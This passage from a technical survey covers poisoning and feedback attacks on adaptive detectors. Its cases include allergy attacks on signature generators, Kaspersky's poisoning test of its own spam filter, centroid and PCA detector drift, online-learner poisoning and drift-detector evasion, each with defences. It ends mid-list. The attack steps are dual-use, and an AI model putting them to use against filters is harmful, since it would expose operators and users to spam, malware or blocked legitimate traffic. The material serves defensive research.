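Suppose a measurement of legitimate traffic follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the detector flags anything more than two estimated standard deviations from the mean. At first it flags 4.6% of legitimate traffic. It then retrains on the remaining traffic, which has a standard deviation of only 0.88, so the limits move inwards and the false-alarm rate rises to 7.9%. The rate reaches 10.0% after the next round and eventually settles at about 14.7%. With limits of three standard deviations, it would rise only from 0.27% to 0.31%.

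This narrowing can happen without an attacker, but it makes an attack more useful. An attacker who can get one kind of legitimate traffic flagged for a week removes it from the next model of normal traffic. New kinds of legitimate traffic can be left out in the same way. If the company opens its Lisbon office and the detector flags Portuguese mail from the first day, retraining never adds that mail to the model.

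### Allergy attacks on signature generators

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) shows how to make a worm defence block normal traffic. The attack targets Autograph, a research system that extracts signatures from suspicious network flows. Autograph treats a machine as a scanner after it makes too many failed connection attempts, and then collects any traffic the machine later sends to the same port in a suspicious pool. It cuts these flows into blocks of bytes and turns the most common blocks into signatures.

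The attacker first uses two machines to make failed connections until Autograph lists them as scanners. The machines then connect properly and send fragments of an ordinary web page request. Autograph finds the fragments in many suspicious flows and generates signatures that match the real request, so the firewall blocks visitors who request that page.

Chung and Mok tested the attack on requests for three university web pages, running ten rounds for each setting. When the fragments were at least as long as Autograph's minimum block, at least eight of the ten rounds produced a signature, and one signature is enough to block the page. The attack succeeded even though Autograph had a blacklist of blocks it may not use as signatures, taken from the target requests and from requests for five related pages. Random fragments often crossed the boundary between two blacklisted blocks and so formed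 a new block that was not on the blacklist. Many of the resulting signatures matched every web request from Internet Explorer, then a dominant browser.

The experiment used recorded traffic from only the two attacking machines. Genuine worms and scans would have competed for space in the suspicious pool, and Chung and Mok argue, without testing it, that twenty attacking machines could outweigh this other traffic. They also analysed eight other systems on paper. They think signature generators are vulnerable when they do not account for how the bytes in a signature contribute to an infection. Vigilante, which traces how an input takes control of a program and derives its filter from that trace, appeared to be safe.

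A blocked request never reaches the web server, so nobody observes that it was harmless. The signature stays active until someone removes it, even if the attacker stops. If the defender collects samples of normal traffic behind the firewall, those samples no longer contain the blocked requests, so later checks against them will not show that the signature blocks harmless requests.

### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

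*How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on the security company Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, describes an attack on the company's DeepQuarantine. This neural network temporarily holds suspicious mail so that the rest of the spam filter can update its rules and scan it again. The network examines only technical headers, including the message identifier and the name of the mail program. It learns from automatic labels, which are the verdicts of Kaspersky's main spam engine.

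In the test, the attacker wanted DeepQuarantine to hold all mail from a rival company. The poisoned examples had headers that imitated the rival's mail and were labeled "spam". In practice, an attacker would get this label by putting obvious advertising or known phishing links in the body, which the main engine checks but DeepQuarantine does not. The engine would label all these messages correctly, but DeepQuarantine would learn to hold the rival's genuine mail because its headers look just the same.

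Once poisoned examples made up more than 5% of the training data, the network strongly favoured quarantining the rival's real messages. Precision and recall hardly changed, partly because the test data contained the same share of poisoned examples, all labelled as spam. Securelist points out that 5% of a 100-million-message training set is 5 million messages, which monitoring would probably detect.

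A second version of the attack needed far fewer poisoned messages. Some mail programs write the time into the message identifier, so the attacker gave every poisoned message a time stamp from the day Kaspersky would release the new model. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned (100,000 of 100 million messages), the network began to treat the rival's mail from that day as suspicious. The attacker would have to know the release date in advance. When the time stamps were set a year in the future, tests before release found no effect.

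The test covers a single round of training, so it provides little evidence about whether the damage would grow. The design may prevent a feedback loop, because the main engine supplies the labels and a message does not become a spam example just because DeepQuarantine wrongly holds it. The loop would still form if the false suspicion led the main engine to adopt a rule against the rival's headers.

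### False alarms that pass from one firm to another

Antivirus companies share samples and verdicts, so one firm's false alarm can become another firm's label. Suppose ten firms each add a file to their blacklist once three others have flagged it. Three false alarms would then lead all ten firms to block the file, and the last to join would see nine confirmations that look independent.

In August 2015 Reuters reported an allegation that Kaspersky Lab had exploited such copying. Two former employees said that the company had tricked competitors' programs into classifying harmless files as malicious (Menn 2015, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*). They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets, and said that some of these programs had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. The alleged attacks peaked between 2009 and 2013, according to Dark Reading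 (2015). The former employees also said that the founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller firms that he thought were copying his software (iTnews, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*).

Krebs on Security (2015) reported that Eugene Kaspersky called the story "complete BS" and said his own company had been a victim of such activity. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that in 2012 an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, a service that shares the verdicts of many scanners, and that false alarms followed at several companies, including its own. Leading vendors discussed the incidents at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013, and the company said it was still unclear who was responsible.

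Kaspersky Lab acknowledged in its statement that it had earlier run an experiment on how false alarms spread, which it then discussed with the industry. The chief executive of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security that both firms had experimented with ways to expose vendors that blindly accepted shared detections. Copying detections was therefore a known weakness, and if Kaspersky's account is right, it did spread false alarms in 2012. The claim that Kaspersky ran a campaign to damage its rivals rests on two anonymous sources.

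### Models that adapt while they classify

Self-training shortens the loop to the interval between two retraining runs, and test-time adaptation shortens it to a single batch. Many test-time adaptation methods recompute the mean and spread of the model's internal features from the batch it is classifying, so each item affects how the model classifies the others.

This can cause false alarms. Suppose a filter gives each item one score, standardises the scores within each batch, and flags anything more than 1.5 standard deviations above the batch mean. If legitimate scores follow a standard normal distribution, it flags 6.7% of them. An attacker then supplies 30 of the 100 items in a batch, all with an unusually harmless score of −1. The batch mean falls to −0.3 and the standard deviation to 0.95. The cut-off drops from 1.5 to 1.13 on the original scale, and the filter flags 12.9% of the other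 legitimate items. Adaptation methods that also train the model to be more confident in its current answers could then carry the error into later batches.

The trigger-based attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, described earlier, relies on the same influence between items in a batch but is designed to be hard to notice. A campaign to make a detector reject ordinary legitimate items would probably be easier to notice, because the detector would flag a larger share of items.

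### How operators respond to too many alarms

When a detector blocks their customers' mail, operators intervene, and their countermeasures usually widen the legitimate class. This helps an attacker whose real aim is to get spam delivered.

In the earlier illustration with normally distributed scores, a flood of blatant spam lowered the threshold from 2.23 to 1.50 and raised false alarms from 12 to 60 a day. Suppose the operator adds 0.73 to the threshold by hand, which brings false alarms back to 12. If the operator doesn't remove this addition when the flood ends, the threshold rises to 2.96 as the estimated prior returns to 10%. The filter then misses 49% of spam instead of 22%. If it uses delivered mail as legitimate training examples, 5.1% of those examples are spam, up from 2.4%.

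Exceptions have a narrower effect, but an attacker can aim for them. Suppose the operator lets through every message with "invoice" in the subject line, which covers 45 of the 900 legitimate messages a day. If all 100 daily spam messages include the word, spam outnumbers legitimate mail by more than two to one under the exception, and all of it enters the training data as legitimate. Removing the exception later would stop the deliveries but would not correct those labels. If the operator switches the filter off but it keeps learning from delivered mail, all spam is labelled legitimate, with or without the word.

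There is little evidence on how often operators do these things under attack. Barreno and colleagues suggested that spammers might hope for this reaction from annoyed users. Chung and Mok write that administrators will turn off a signature generator if they have to check every signature by hand, but they base this on experience, not a survey.

### Reviewing a random sample of flagged items

The most direct remedy for one-sided feedback is to have someone check some of the flagged items. In the toy example, the spam folder receives 5,000 spam messages and 100 misfiled ones in the first week after the attack. A random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one misfiled message. An attacker can lower that chance to 77% by sending another 5,100 blatant spam messages.

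Reviewers can also use the sample to repair the training data. If they check a random 10% of flagged messages, they can give each legitimate message they find a weight of ten in training. On average, the weighted messages make up for the 100 missing examples, with a standard deviation of 30, but this takes 510 checks a week. Sampling by word takes fewer checks. When a word's score has just passed 0.5, a reviewer can check ten of the 110 flagged messages that contain it, and about nine will be legitimate.

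Sculley's *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering* studies filters that request labels only for selected messages, because trustworthy labels may be costly. If a filter requests labels only for messages near its threshold, an attacker can keep false alarms from being reviewed by pushing their scores far above it. The ten-word business message in the dictionary-attack example scored 0.996, which looks like clear spam. Some messages therefore have to be chosen for review at random, regardless of score.

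Someone also has to judge the released messages. Leaving this to the recipients takes no work from the operator but delivers real spam to them, including phishing. Using analysts is safer, but they would have to read private mail.

### Delaying training

An operator can also wait before training on new mail, to give users time to correct false alarms. If a two-week delay raises the share of corrected false alarms in the toy example from 50% to 60%, the word crosses the tipping point. But if nobody checks the spam folder during the delay, the same loop runs two weeks later.

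The delay also postpones learning about new spam. DeepQuarantine reduces this drawback by holding only suspicious messages and rescanning them under newer rules. In one version of Kaspersky's attack, the poisoned messages had time stamps a year ahead. No practical delay would have helped against it, because the messages were correctly labeled as spam from the start and had no visible effect until the stamped date.

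### Protected reference sets

A reference set is a collection of verified legitimate items that new data cannot change. Its most obvious use is as permanent training data, but this may not stop a loop that has already started. Suppose the toy filter learns the legitimate class entirely from a fixed set in which the word occurs in 2% of messages. Each week it still files 100 legitimate messages containing the word as spam, along with 10 actual spam messages that contain it, so the word appears in 110 of the 5,100 new spam examples, or 2.2%. The score stays at 0.52, and the filter keeps misfiling legitimate messages.

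The set works better as a test before release. A new version of the toy filter would suddenly flag 100 of 5,000 reference messages, and the operator could keep the old version. Overall accuracy can hide such a change, so the method Kaspersky describes on Securelist compares all the scores that the old and new models give to legitimate mail. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. Kaspersky estimated normal variation by comparing models trained on clean data from different periods. Standard statistical tests had not helped, because large samples showed significant differences even between clean models, and small samples often missed the rival's mail. The new test detected the poisoned models except those with the delayed time stamps.

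Checking a signature against a reference set reveals false alarms only on the kinds of legitimate items in the set. Chung and Mok describe an allergy attack that exploits this limit by targeting future traffic. News sites often put the date in their web addresses, so an attacker can induce a signature for next week's date. The signature passes the check because it matches nothing in a collection of current traffic, but it blocks the pages when they appear. *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), by the same two researchers, describes two attacks designed to get past such checks. In experiments with the signature generators Polygraph and Hamsa, the attacks would block between 10% and 100% of requests to CNN, Amazon and Google, with pages weighted by importance.

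Operators can add recent mail to keep the reference set current, but they need to check each addition independently of the filter. Without this check, if they add mail that the filter recently accepted, the set will be missing the same legitimate messages as the filter's training data.

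## How fast an online learner can be moved

An attacker who can influence many rounds of training can move a classifier in small steps, none of which looks unusual. How far the classifier moves depends on the order of the training data, how long the classifier retains them and the share the attacker supplies. The clearest results come from *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012), which derives limits on the damage an attacker can do to a very simple anomaly detector.

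### A detector with a moving centre

The detector treats each item, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space. It computes the mean of n legitimate training points and flags any new point farther than a fixed radius r from this centre, without modelling a malicious class. Only accepted points enter the mean, so the centre follows gradual changes in legitimate traffic. The operator sets the radius by hand, because attackers could manipulate an automatically adjusted radius as well as the centre.

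Kloft and Laskov consider an attacker who wants the detector to accept an exploit that lies outside the radius. They assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current centre, which is plausible for someone who can watch the same traffic. The attacker can add points but not alter or delete them. The best choice is a point just inside the edge, on the line from the centre to the exploit. The detector accepts it, and the centre and edge shift slightly towards the exploit, so the next point can lie a little further out.

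Let D be the distance that the centre has moved towards the exploit, measured in radii. If the exploit starts 0.18 radii outside the edge, the attack succeeds when D reaches 0.18. A detector that remembers everything averages the i-th attack point with all earlier ones, so that point moves the centre by only r/(n + i). Adding up these steps gives

D ≤ 1/(n + 1) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. If the memory has a fixed size, each new point replaces old data and moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it:

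D = i/n

The table shows how many attack points each kind of detector withstands when it starts with 1,000 legitimate points and the attacker supplies all the new traffic.

| Distance to move, in radii | Points needed, growing memory | Points needed, fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | at least 198 | 180 |
| 1 | at least 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 2 | at least 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 | at least 19,086 | 3,000 |

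A growing memory gives strong protection only when the attacker has to move the learner a long way. In the web traffic that Kloft and Laskov tested, no exploit lay more than about 0.18 radii outside the edge, and over that distance a growing memory increases the number of points the attacker must inject by only a tenth.

The formula for fixed memory is exact when the detector removes an average of its old points, and holds on average when it removes one at random. Kloft and Laskov found that the centre still moved at a steady rate when the detector removed the stored point closest to the new one, a rule that might seem safer because it keeps the memory diverse. Their simulation used 100 stored points and 500 attack points. With two features, the centre moved about as slowly as under growing memory, but with 100 features it moved faster than under the averaging rule.

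### When legitimate traffic pulls back

An attacker rarely controls all the traffic. Suppose a share ν of the arriving points comes from the attacker and the rest comes from legitimate users, whose average stays at the original centre. In a detector with fixed memory, an attack point pushes the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. A legitimate point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the displacement approaches

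D = ν / (1 − ν)

After i points of both kinds, the expected displacement is

E(D_i) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] · ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, with 10% by 0.11 and with 20% by 0.25. Attacking for longer does not move it further, apart from random fluctuations, which are small when the memory is long. As with exponential forgetting of the prior, the length of the memory affects how fast the estimate moves but not where it settles.

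The limit ν/(1 − ν) is also the number of attack points per legitimate point. An exploit 0.18 radii outside the edge therefore requires 18 attack requests for every 100 legitimate ones. The attacker must send 180,000 requests a day to a site that receives a million legitimate ones, but only 180 to a site that receives a thousand. Kloft and Laskov expect this volume to deter attacks on highly visible sites, but a server with little traffic has much less protection.

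The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting all legitimate traffic. As the centre moves, however, some legitimate points on the far side fall outside the radius and stop pulling it back, so the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap α on the share of legitimate points that the detector rejects. If the false-alarm rate exceeds α, the system returns to a safe earlier state. If legitimate traffic is symmetric along the direction of the attack, the expected displacement then satisfies

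E(D) ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic, the limit is 0.053 if there are no false alarms, 0.058 if the false-alarm rate is capped at 0.5%, and 0.170 if it is capped at 10%. To enforce the cap, the operator needs a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough for the estimate. As with the reference sets described earlier, the operator cannot base this estimate on accepted traffic alone.

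### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on ten days of web traffic from a German research institute. They sampled 2,950 of about 145,000 requests and described each by the three-byte sequences it contained. The malicious data consisted of 69 instances of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for security testing.

When the attacker supplied all the new traffic, a detector with 250 stored requests accepted the exploit after the attacker sent requests equal to 2% to 35% of that number. The centre moved at about half the speed given by the simple formula, partly because not every point in the feature space corresponds to a valid request.

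For an attacker with limited traffic, the formula predicted that the closest exploit, 0.058 radii outside the edge, would require 5.5% of all requests, and the furthest, at 0.179 radii, would require 15.2%. Simulations agreed well with these predictions. The attack on the closest exploit failed with 4.5% of the traffic and succeeded with 6%, while the attack on the furthest failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

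Capping false alarms at 0.5% did not disrupt normal operation in this setting. But the simulated legitimate requests came from a fixed pool, so they did not drift. On a real server, a new web application could push false alarms above the cap and return the detector to its old state just when it needs to adapt.

### Gradual poisoning of a network-wide detector

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a similar attack on a detector that monitors traffic volumes across a whole network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the data vary most. It treats variation along these directions as normal and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. An attacker who plans to flood one target can first add irregular extra traffic along the same route, so that after retraining the detector treats this variation as normal too. If the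 detector retrains every week, the attacker can add a little more each time.

In an invented example, traffic on link A has a standard deviation of 10 units, and traffic on link B varies independently with a standard deviation of 5. PCA with one component treats only variation on A as normal. An attacker who wants to flood B adds bursts of 22 units in a fifth of all time intervals. This raises the variance on B from 25 to 102, just above the 100 on A, so the component switches to B. If the 22-unit bursts started suddenly, they would set off an alarm at three standard deviations, or 15 units. To avoid this, the attacker can begin with bursts of 10 units and enlarge them as the detector learns a wider range.

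The defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with a measure of spread based on medians, which is much less sensitive to a minority of extreme values. In the example, this measure rises from 3.4 to 4.7 on B, still below the 6.7 on A, so the detector keeps the correct direction. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold with a distribution that allows for more extreme values. In experiments by Rubinstein and colleagues, gradual poisoning greatly increased the miss rate of ordinary PCA and did much less damage to ANTIDOTE. Medians stop helping once the attacker alters about half of the intervals, and an occasional burst pattern from legitimate users will look as suspicious as an attack.

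### Why order matters to gradient learners

Many classifiers learn by online gradient descent, which adjusts the weights w after each example to reduce the error on it:

w ← w − η_t · (gradient of the loss on example t)

The learning rate η_t controls the size of each update. With a constant rate, recent examples count most. If a learner estimates a simple average with η = 0.01, the last 100 of 10,000 examples carry 63% of the weight and the first 100 have almost no influence. If the rate falls as 1/t, every example has equal weight, so any 100 of them carry 1%.

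The best time to attack also depends on when the attacker wants the errors to occur. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, distinguish two settings. In the semi-online setting, only the final classifier matters to the attacker, as when a company trains a classifier on a stream and then deploys it. In the fully-online setting, the classifier is in use while it learns, as with a spam filter that retrains every week, and the attacker tries to maximise its total error over the whole period.

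In this study, both kinds of attacker know the entire stream in advance and can alter a limited number of examples. Changing one example affects every later set of weights, so Wang and Chaudhuri traced its effect through the later updates to search for the most damaging changes. They tested streams of 400 examples from four data sets, including one of spam. For the semi-online aim, the attacks mostly changed examples near the end of the stream if the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and near the start if it fell quickly. For the fully-online aim, the best strategy was usually either to make some changes early and spread the others over the rest of the stream, or to spread all of them evenly.

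These attacks did more damage than label flips or attacks that ignored the order of the data, except on a simple artificial data set. Learners whose learning rate fell quickly were the most vulnerable, probably because a few early examples largely determined their weights. Damaging only the final classifier was easier than causing errors throughout. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no classifier depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the weights from the second half of training, but did not test this defence.

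### Steering a learner towards false labels

A real attacker usually sees only the data that have already arrived, so they must choose each attack example without knowing what data will come next. Each example changes the learner, which affects the attacker's later options. Engineers call this a control problem. The learner's weights are the state, the attacker's data are the controls, and the attacker weighs the effort of each change against the progress it brings.

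Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, solved a simple version of this problem. A "teacher" model supplies correct labels, a "student" model learns from them, and an attacker wants the student to imitate a different target model. The labels are numbers, so the attacker can change them partly. With an action of strength a, the student receives

label = (1 − a) · correct label + a · target label

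If the attacker uses the same strength for a long time and the student is a linear model learning from large batches, the student settles at a fraction a of the way from the teacher to the target. Apart from a common factor, its remaining distance from the target costs the attacker (1 − a)², and altering the labels costs C · a², where C measures how expensive changes are. The sum is smallest at

a = 1 / (1 + C)

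The student moves closer to the target as the penalty C on the attacker's changes falls, and this gradual movement can cause a sudden collapse in accuracy. Suppose the target always gives the opposite of the correct answer. When the student has moved a fraction a of the way to the target, its output is 1 − 2a times the correct value, which has the right sign as long as a is below one half. Every classification is correct at C = 1.1, where a is 0.48, and wrong at C = 0.9, where a is 0.53. In this idealised case, an operator who watches only accuracy would see no warning before the collapse, although the student's outputs would have shrunk almost to zero.

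The learning rate has little effect on where the student settles, but it determines how long the attack takes. In the linear model, the characteristic time is the number of features divided by the learning rate, so halving the rate doubles the time. A lower rate therefore delays the attack but doesn't prevent it, and a longer memory has the same effect in the centroid detector.

An attacker who looks only one step ahead does better with small batches, because it can adjust the strength of the attack to individual examples. At C = 1, it moves the student 75% of the way to the target if examples arrive one at a time, 55% in batches of ten and 50% in very large batches. An attacker who can choose a separate strength for every example reaches 75% at any batch size. If the attacker can alter only a tenth of the labels in large batches, the student moves only 9% of the way.

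An attacker that looked only one step ahead did almost as well as one that knew the whole future stream. This suggests that keeping future data from an attacker protects the learner little, at least when all examples come from the same distribution. Accuracy also dropped suddenly in tests with neural networks on images of digits and of cats and dogs. But the simulated attacker knew the student's weights, could alter every label in most tests, and faced no defence.

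### Filters that make poisoning fast or impossible

A learner can discard unusual examples before it trains on them. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examines when such filters work for online logistic regression. In its main analysis, the attacker knows the whole clean stream, can insert examples anywhere in it and wants to bring the final weights close to a chosen target.

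The answer depends on which directions the filter leaves open. Each training step adds a positive multiple of an example to the weights, or subtracts it if the example belongs to the other class. To treat both classes alike, one can reverse the sign of every example that the learner subtracts. There are then three regimes:

- Poisoning is fast if the filter accepts even very small examples that point from the current weights to the target. Reducing the remaining distance from 10% to 1% of its original size then takes about as many examples as reducing it from 100% to 10%.
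- Poisoning is impossible if all accepted examples lie in a convex region that contains no point in the required direction. No sum of positive steps can then lead to the target, however many examples the attacker sends.
- Between these cases, the filter accepts some examples in the right direction but no very small ones. The attack may be fast, slow or impossible, depending on the details.

A filter that only limits the size of examples always allows fast poisoning, because it accepts small examples in every direction. Lowering the limit slows the attack but also discards more clean data. A second filter rejects examples that lie too far from the centre of their class. It also allows fast poisoning if it accepts an example whose features are all zero. The "slab" filter measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. Both centre-based filters compute the centres from clean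 data that the attacker cannot change.

Wang and colleagues tested the filters on four data sets, with 80 to 200 attack examples per stream. The slab filter gave the best protection. It could make the attacker's chosen target unreachable while accepting 70% to 80% of clean examples. The attacker might still damage the learner by reaching a less ambitious target.

Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker a more realistic task, in which it saw only past data, could insert examples only at fixed times and tried to cause errors throughout the stream. They also use the term "fully-online" for this case, although the 2018 study used it only to describe the attacker's aim.

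Under these conditions, the damage depended strongly on how easy the classes were to learn. In a theoretical case with one feature, an attacker who added one example for every ten clean ones could cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples, and clean data corrected the poisoning quickly. In a second case, each clean example showed only one of 10,000 features. Clean data corrected the poisoning very slowly here, and the same attacker could almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

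The pattern was similar when attackers supplied 10% of the stream. Error rates were lowest on medical data with nine features and highest on film reviews with 100. On the reviews, attacks against weak filters caused more errors than there were attack examples. The slab filter again worked best. Most filters did best when they accepted 70% or 90% of the data, because stricter filters removed too many clean examples and looser ones let the attack through.

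Fixed class centres also become outdated as legitimate mail changes. An operator could build new filters from recent data, but Kloft and Laskov warn that this again lets attackers poison the filter. They discuss a method that uses models of earlier traffic to clean the data for the next model. An attacker who knows those models can design points that all of them accept, and so poison the new one.

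### Drift detectors under attack

A drift detector detects when an online learner's data have changed. One common type monitors the error rate and, after a significant rise, discards the old model and trains a new one on recent data. An attacker can trigger this reset.

Suppose a filter normally misclassifies 3.4% of messages, as in the earlier illustration, and the drift detector checks every 1,000 labelled messages. The standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so an alarm set at three standard errors above the normal rate goes off at 5.1%, which takes about 18 additional mistakes. If the filter then replaces an archive of 100,000 messages with the latest 1,000, an attacker who wrote 100 of those messages controls 10% of the training data instead of 0.1%. In the centroid detector, cutting the memory from 100,000 points to 1,000 would let each attack point move the centre 100 times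 as far.

The same detector can miss a slow attack if it compares each period only with the one before. A rise of half a percentage point a week is small compared with random variation, so it would probably cause no alarm, but over 20 weeks it would raise the error rate from 3.4% to 13.4%. Comparing each week with the original rate would reveal the change after about four weeks, but would also raise an alarm whenever legitimate mail gradually became harder to classify. Both comparisons fail if users do not report the errors.

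Other drift detectors need no labels and look for items that differ from the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested two of them, CADE and Transcendent, alongside a neural network that classifies malware. CADE compresses each program's features into a short description and measures how far that description lies from the centre of each class. Transcendent compares how well a program fits its predicted class with how well earlier members of that class fit.

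Analysts inspected the 500 programs that the drift detector ranked as most unusual, out of 4,103 in a collection of Android apps and 6,212 in a second collection. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the malware harmless and the drift detector did not rank it among these 500. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data, could add features to programs but not remove any, and could not choose false labels.

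Larger changes to the malware generally worked better against the classifier alone. In the second collection, the success rate rose from about 78% with the smallest changes to between 96% and 100% with the largest. When CADE was also present, larger changes could reduce success because the altered programs no longer resembled anything in the training data. Adding more poisoned programs could also lower the success rate against CADE, and against Transcendent when it used the same kind of compressed description. Yang and colleagues explain that the compressed description has limited room near the harmless class, so training moves some poisoned programs away from that class.

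Transcendent was easier to evade when it relied on features learned by the malware classifier. A drift detector therefore seems to add more protection if it represents programs differently from the classifier it checks. The results do not show how the whole system would hold up over many months. The poisoning tests covered one round of retraining, and every program added came from the attacker. They did not cover attempts to use up the analysts' time with strange but harmless programs.

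### Adapting quickly or resisting attack

A learner needs to follow real changes while limiting what an attacker can do in the same time. The table compares two times for the centroid model, and assumes that a server receives 10,000 requests a day and that the detector accepts all legitimate traffic. The first is how long the detector takes to absorb 90% of a lasting change in legitimate traffic. The second is how long an attacker who supplies 16% of all requests takes to get the detector to accept an exploit that lies 0.18 radii outside the edge.

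| Memory | Time to absorb 90% of a real change | Time for the attack to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1,000 requests | 5.5 hours | 8 hours |
| Fixed, 10,000 requests | 2.3 days | 3.5 days |
| Fixed, 100,000 requests | 23 days | 35 days |
| Growing from 10,000 requests | 9 days | 31 days |

Lengthening a fixed memory slows the detector's adaptation to legitimate traffic as much as it slows the attack. With a growing memory, the detector would after a year need about nine more years to absorb 90% of another change. If the attacker's share fell from 16% to 14%, the attack would fail on average with any of these memories, and adaptation would not slow. Limits on how much each source can contribute, where they work, therefore avoid the trade-off between fast adaptation and resistance to attack.

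A longer memory can still help if people check the data, because a check takes the same time however slowly the learner moves. A week-long audit would come too late for a detector that remembers 10,000 requests, but in time for one that remembers 100,000. The operator could also run both a fast and a slow detector. By the time the attack has moved a detector with 1,000 stored requests by 0.18 radii, one with 100,000 has moved by only 0.005. The operator could tell from the gap between their centres that something has changed, but not whether an attacker caused it.

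## How to build an attack into the evaluation

An operator who has to choose a memory length, a limit on the prior or a filter for training data needs to know how each option performs under attack. Cross-validation can't measure this, because it draws training and test data from the same pool. Biggio and colleagues developed a framework to measure it. The designer describes an attacker, works out how that attacker would change the training and test data, and measures the classifier's performance on the changed data.

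### Describing the attacker

The description has four parts:

- **Goal:** the kind of harm and its target, such as getting as much spam as possible delivered or having one supplier's bid blocked.
- **Knowledge:** what the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its fitted parameters, and what feedback the attacker receives.
- **Capability:** whether the attacker can alter training data, test data or both, whether this changes the class priors, how many items of each class the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can change.
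- **Strategy:** the best way to reach the goal with that knowledge and capability.

The designer expresses the strategy in numbers by adding a variable A to the model of the data. A is true for items that the attacker has manipulated and false for all others:

p(X,Y,A) = p(Y) p(A|Y) p(X|Y,A)

The training and test data each have their own version of this distribution, and any part the attack does not affect stays as it was at design time. The table shows three attacks from earlier sections in this form, where Y is the label the learner receives.

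| Attack on the training data | Share labelled malicious | Manipulated items | Their features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of 800 blatant messages a day | rises from 10% to 50% | 89% of the malicious class | blatant spam |
| Dictionary attack with 101 messages | rises from 50% to 50.5% | 2% of the malicious class | spam containing a whole dictionary |
| 500 spam messages relabelled as legitimate | falls from 50% to 45% | 9% of the legitimate class | ordinary spam |

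A short sampling algorithm then builds the data sets:

1. Draw a class y from p(Y).
2. Draw a from p(A|Y = y) to decide whether the item is manipulated.
3. Draw the features from p(X|Y = y, A = a). If no formula exists for this distribution, pick an item at random, with replacement, from a collection of such items.
4. Add the item to the data set and repeat until the set is large enough.

The designer applies this procedure to each pair of training and test sets from an ordinary resampling method and averages the results. The collection of manipulated items can come from any attack program, so the designer can reuse simulators written for a single application.

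### An experiment with intrusion detection

Biggio and colleagues tested the framework on a detector that models only normal web traffic. The detector describes each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, ignoring byte order. An attacker can therefore shuffle the bytes of an intrusion to get a harmless packet with the same features. If the detector trains on such packets as normal traffic, it may later accept the real intrusion.

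The training set held 20,000 legitimate packets from one day, and the test set held 20,000 from the next day plus 205 malicious packets. The attack added as many as 20,000 packets to the training set, enough to make up half of it. The algorithm drew these packets from only 205 originals, so each original appeared about 98 times on average when all 20,000 were added.

The designer had to choose a value for γ in the support vector machine's RBF kernel, which measures the similarity of two packets at distance d as exp(−γd²). Without an attack, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. Once attack packets made up about 1% of the training data, γ = 0.5 performed worse. With γ = 0.01, performance fell only above 30% contamination, and then very slightly.

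The difference arises because γ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two packets three units apart have a similarity of 1% with γ = 0.5 and 91% with γ = 0.01. With γ = 0.5, the detector's model of normal traffic has a narrow peak around every training packet, including each planted one, so an intrusion that matches a planted packet falls on a peak. With γ = 0.01, the many legitimate packets determine a smooth overall shape, and a few outliers barely change it. A contamination of 1% corresponds to about 200 planted packets, roughly one for each intrusion in the test set.

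The experiment pessimistically assumes that the planted packets copy the features of the test intrusions exactly. An intruder preparing a single known exploit could do this, but the test assumes the same preparation for all 205 malicious packets. Exact copying matters most for γ = 0.5, because a narrow peak lets through only close matches. Biggio and colleagues still recommend γ = 0.01 unless the designer thinks an attacker could not realistically supply more than 1% of the training data.

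In their spam example, eight models with similar accuracy on unaltered mail differed widely once spammers could add or disguise words.

### Why independent sampling misses feedback

The sampling algorithm draws each item independently from a fixed distribution. But in an online learner, the label of a new item can depend on the current classifier, and therefore on everything it learned before. In the earlier toy filter, the effect of the same 101 attack messages faded under correct labels and grew under self-training. A test with one round of training cannot distinguish these two cases.

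Biggio and colleagues recognise that some attackers construct each item in response to the current training set, so they adapt the algorithm to create the unmanipulated items first and then add attack items one at a time. The adapted algorithm still leaves out the verdicts that turn later legitimate messages into false spam examples, and it does not represent timing. A hundred planted messages make up the same share of the training set whether they arrive in one day or over a year.

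### Keeping the data in time order

To include feedback, a test has to process data in the order in which they arrived. Malware research provides a model for this. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed rules for time-ordered evaluation, which Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, applied to a larger collection of 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. The rules have three requirements:

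- Every training item must be older than every test item.
- Within each test period, malicious and legitimate items must come from the same time window.
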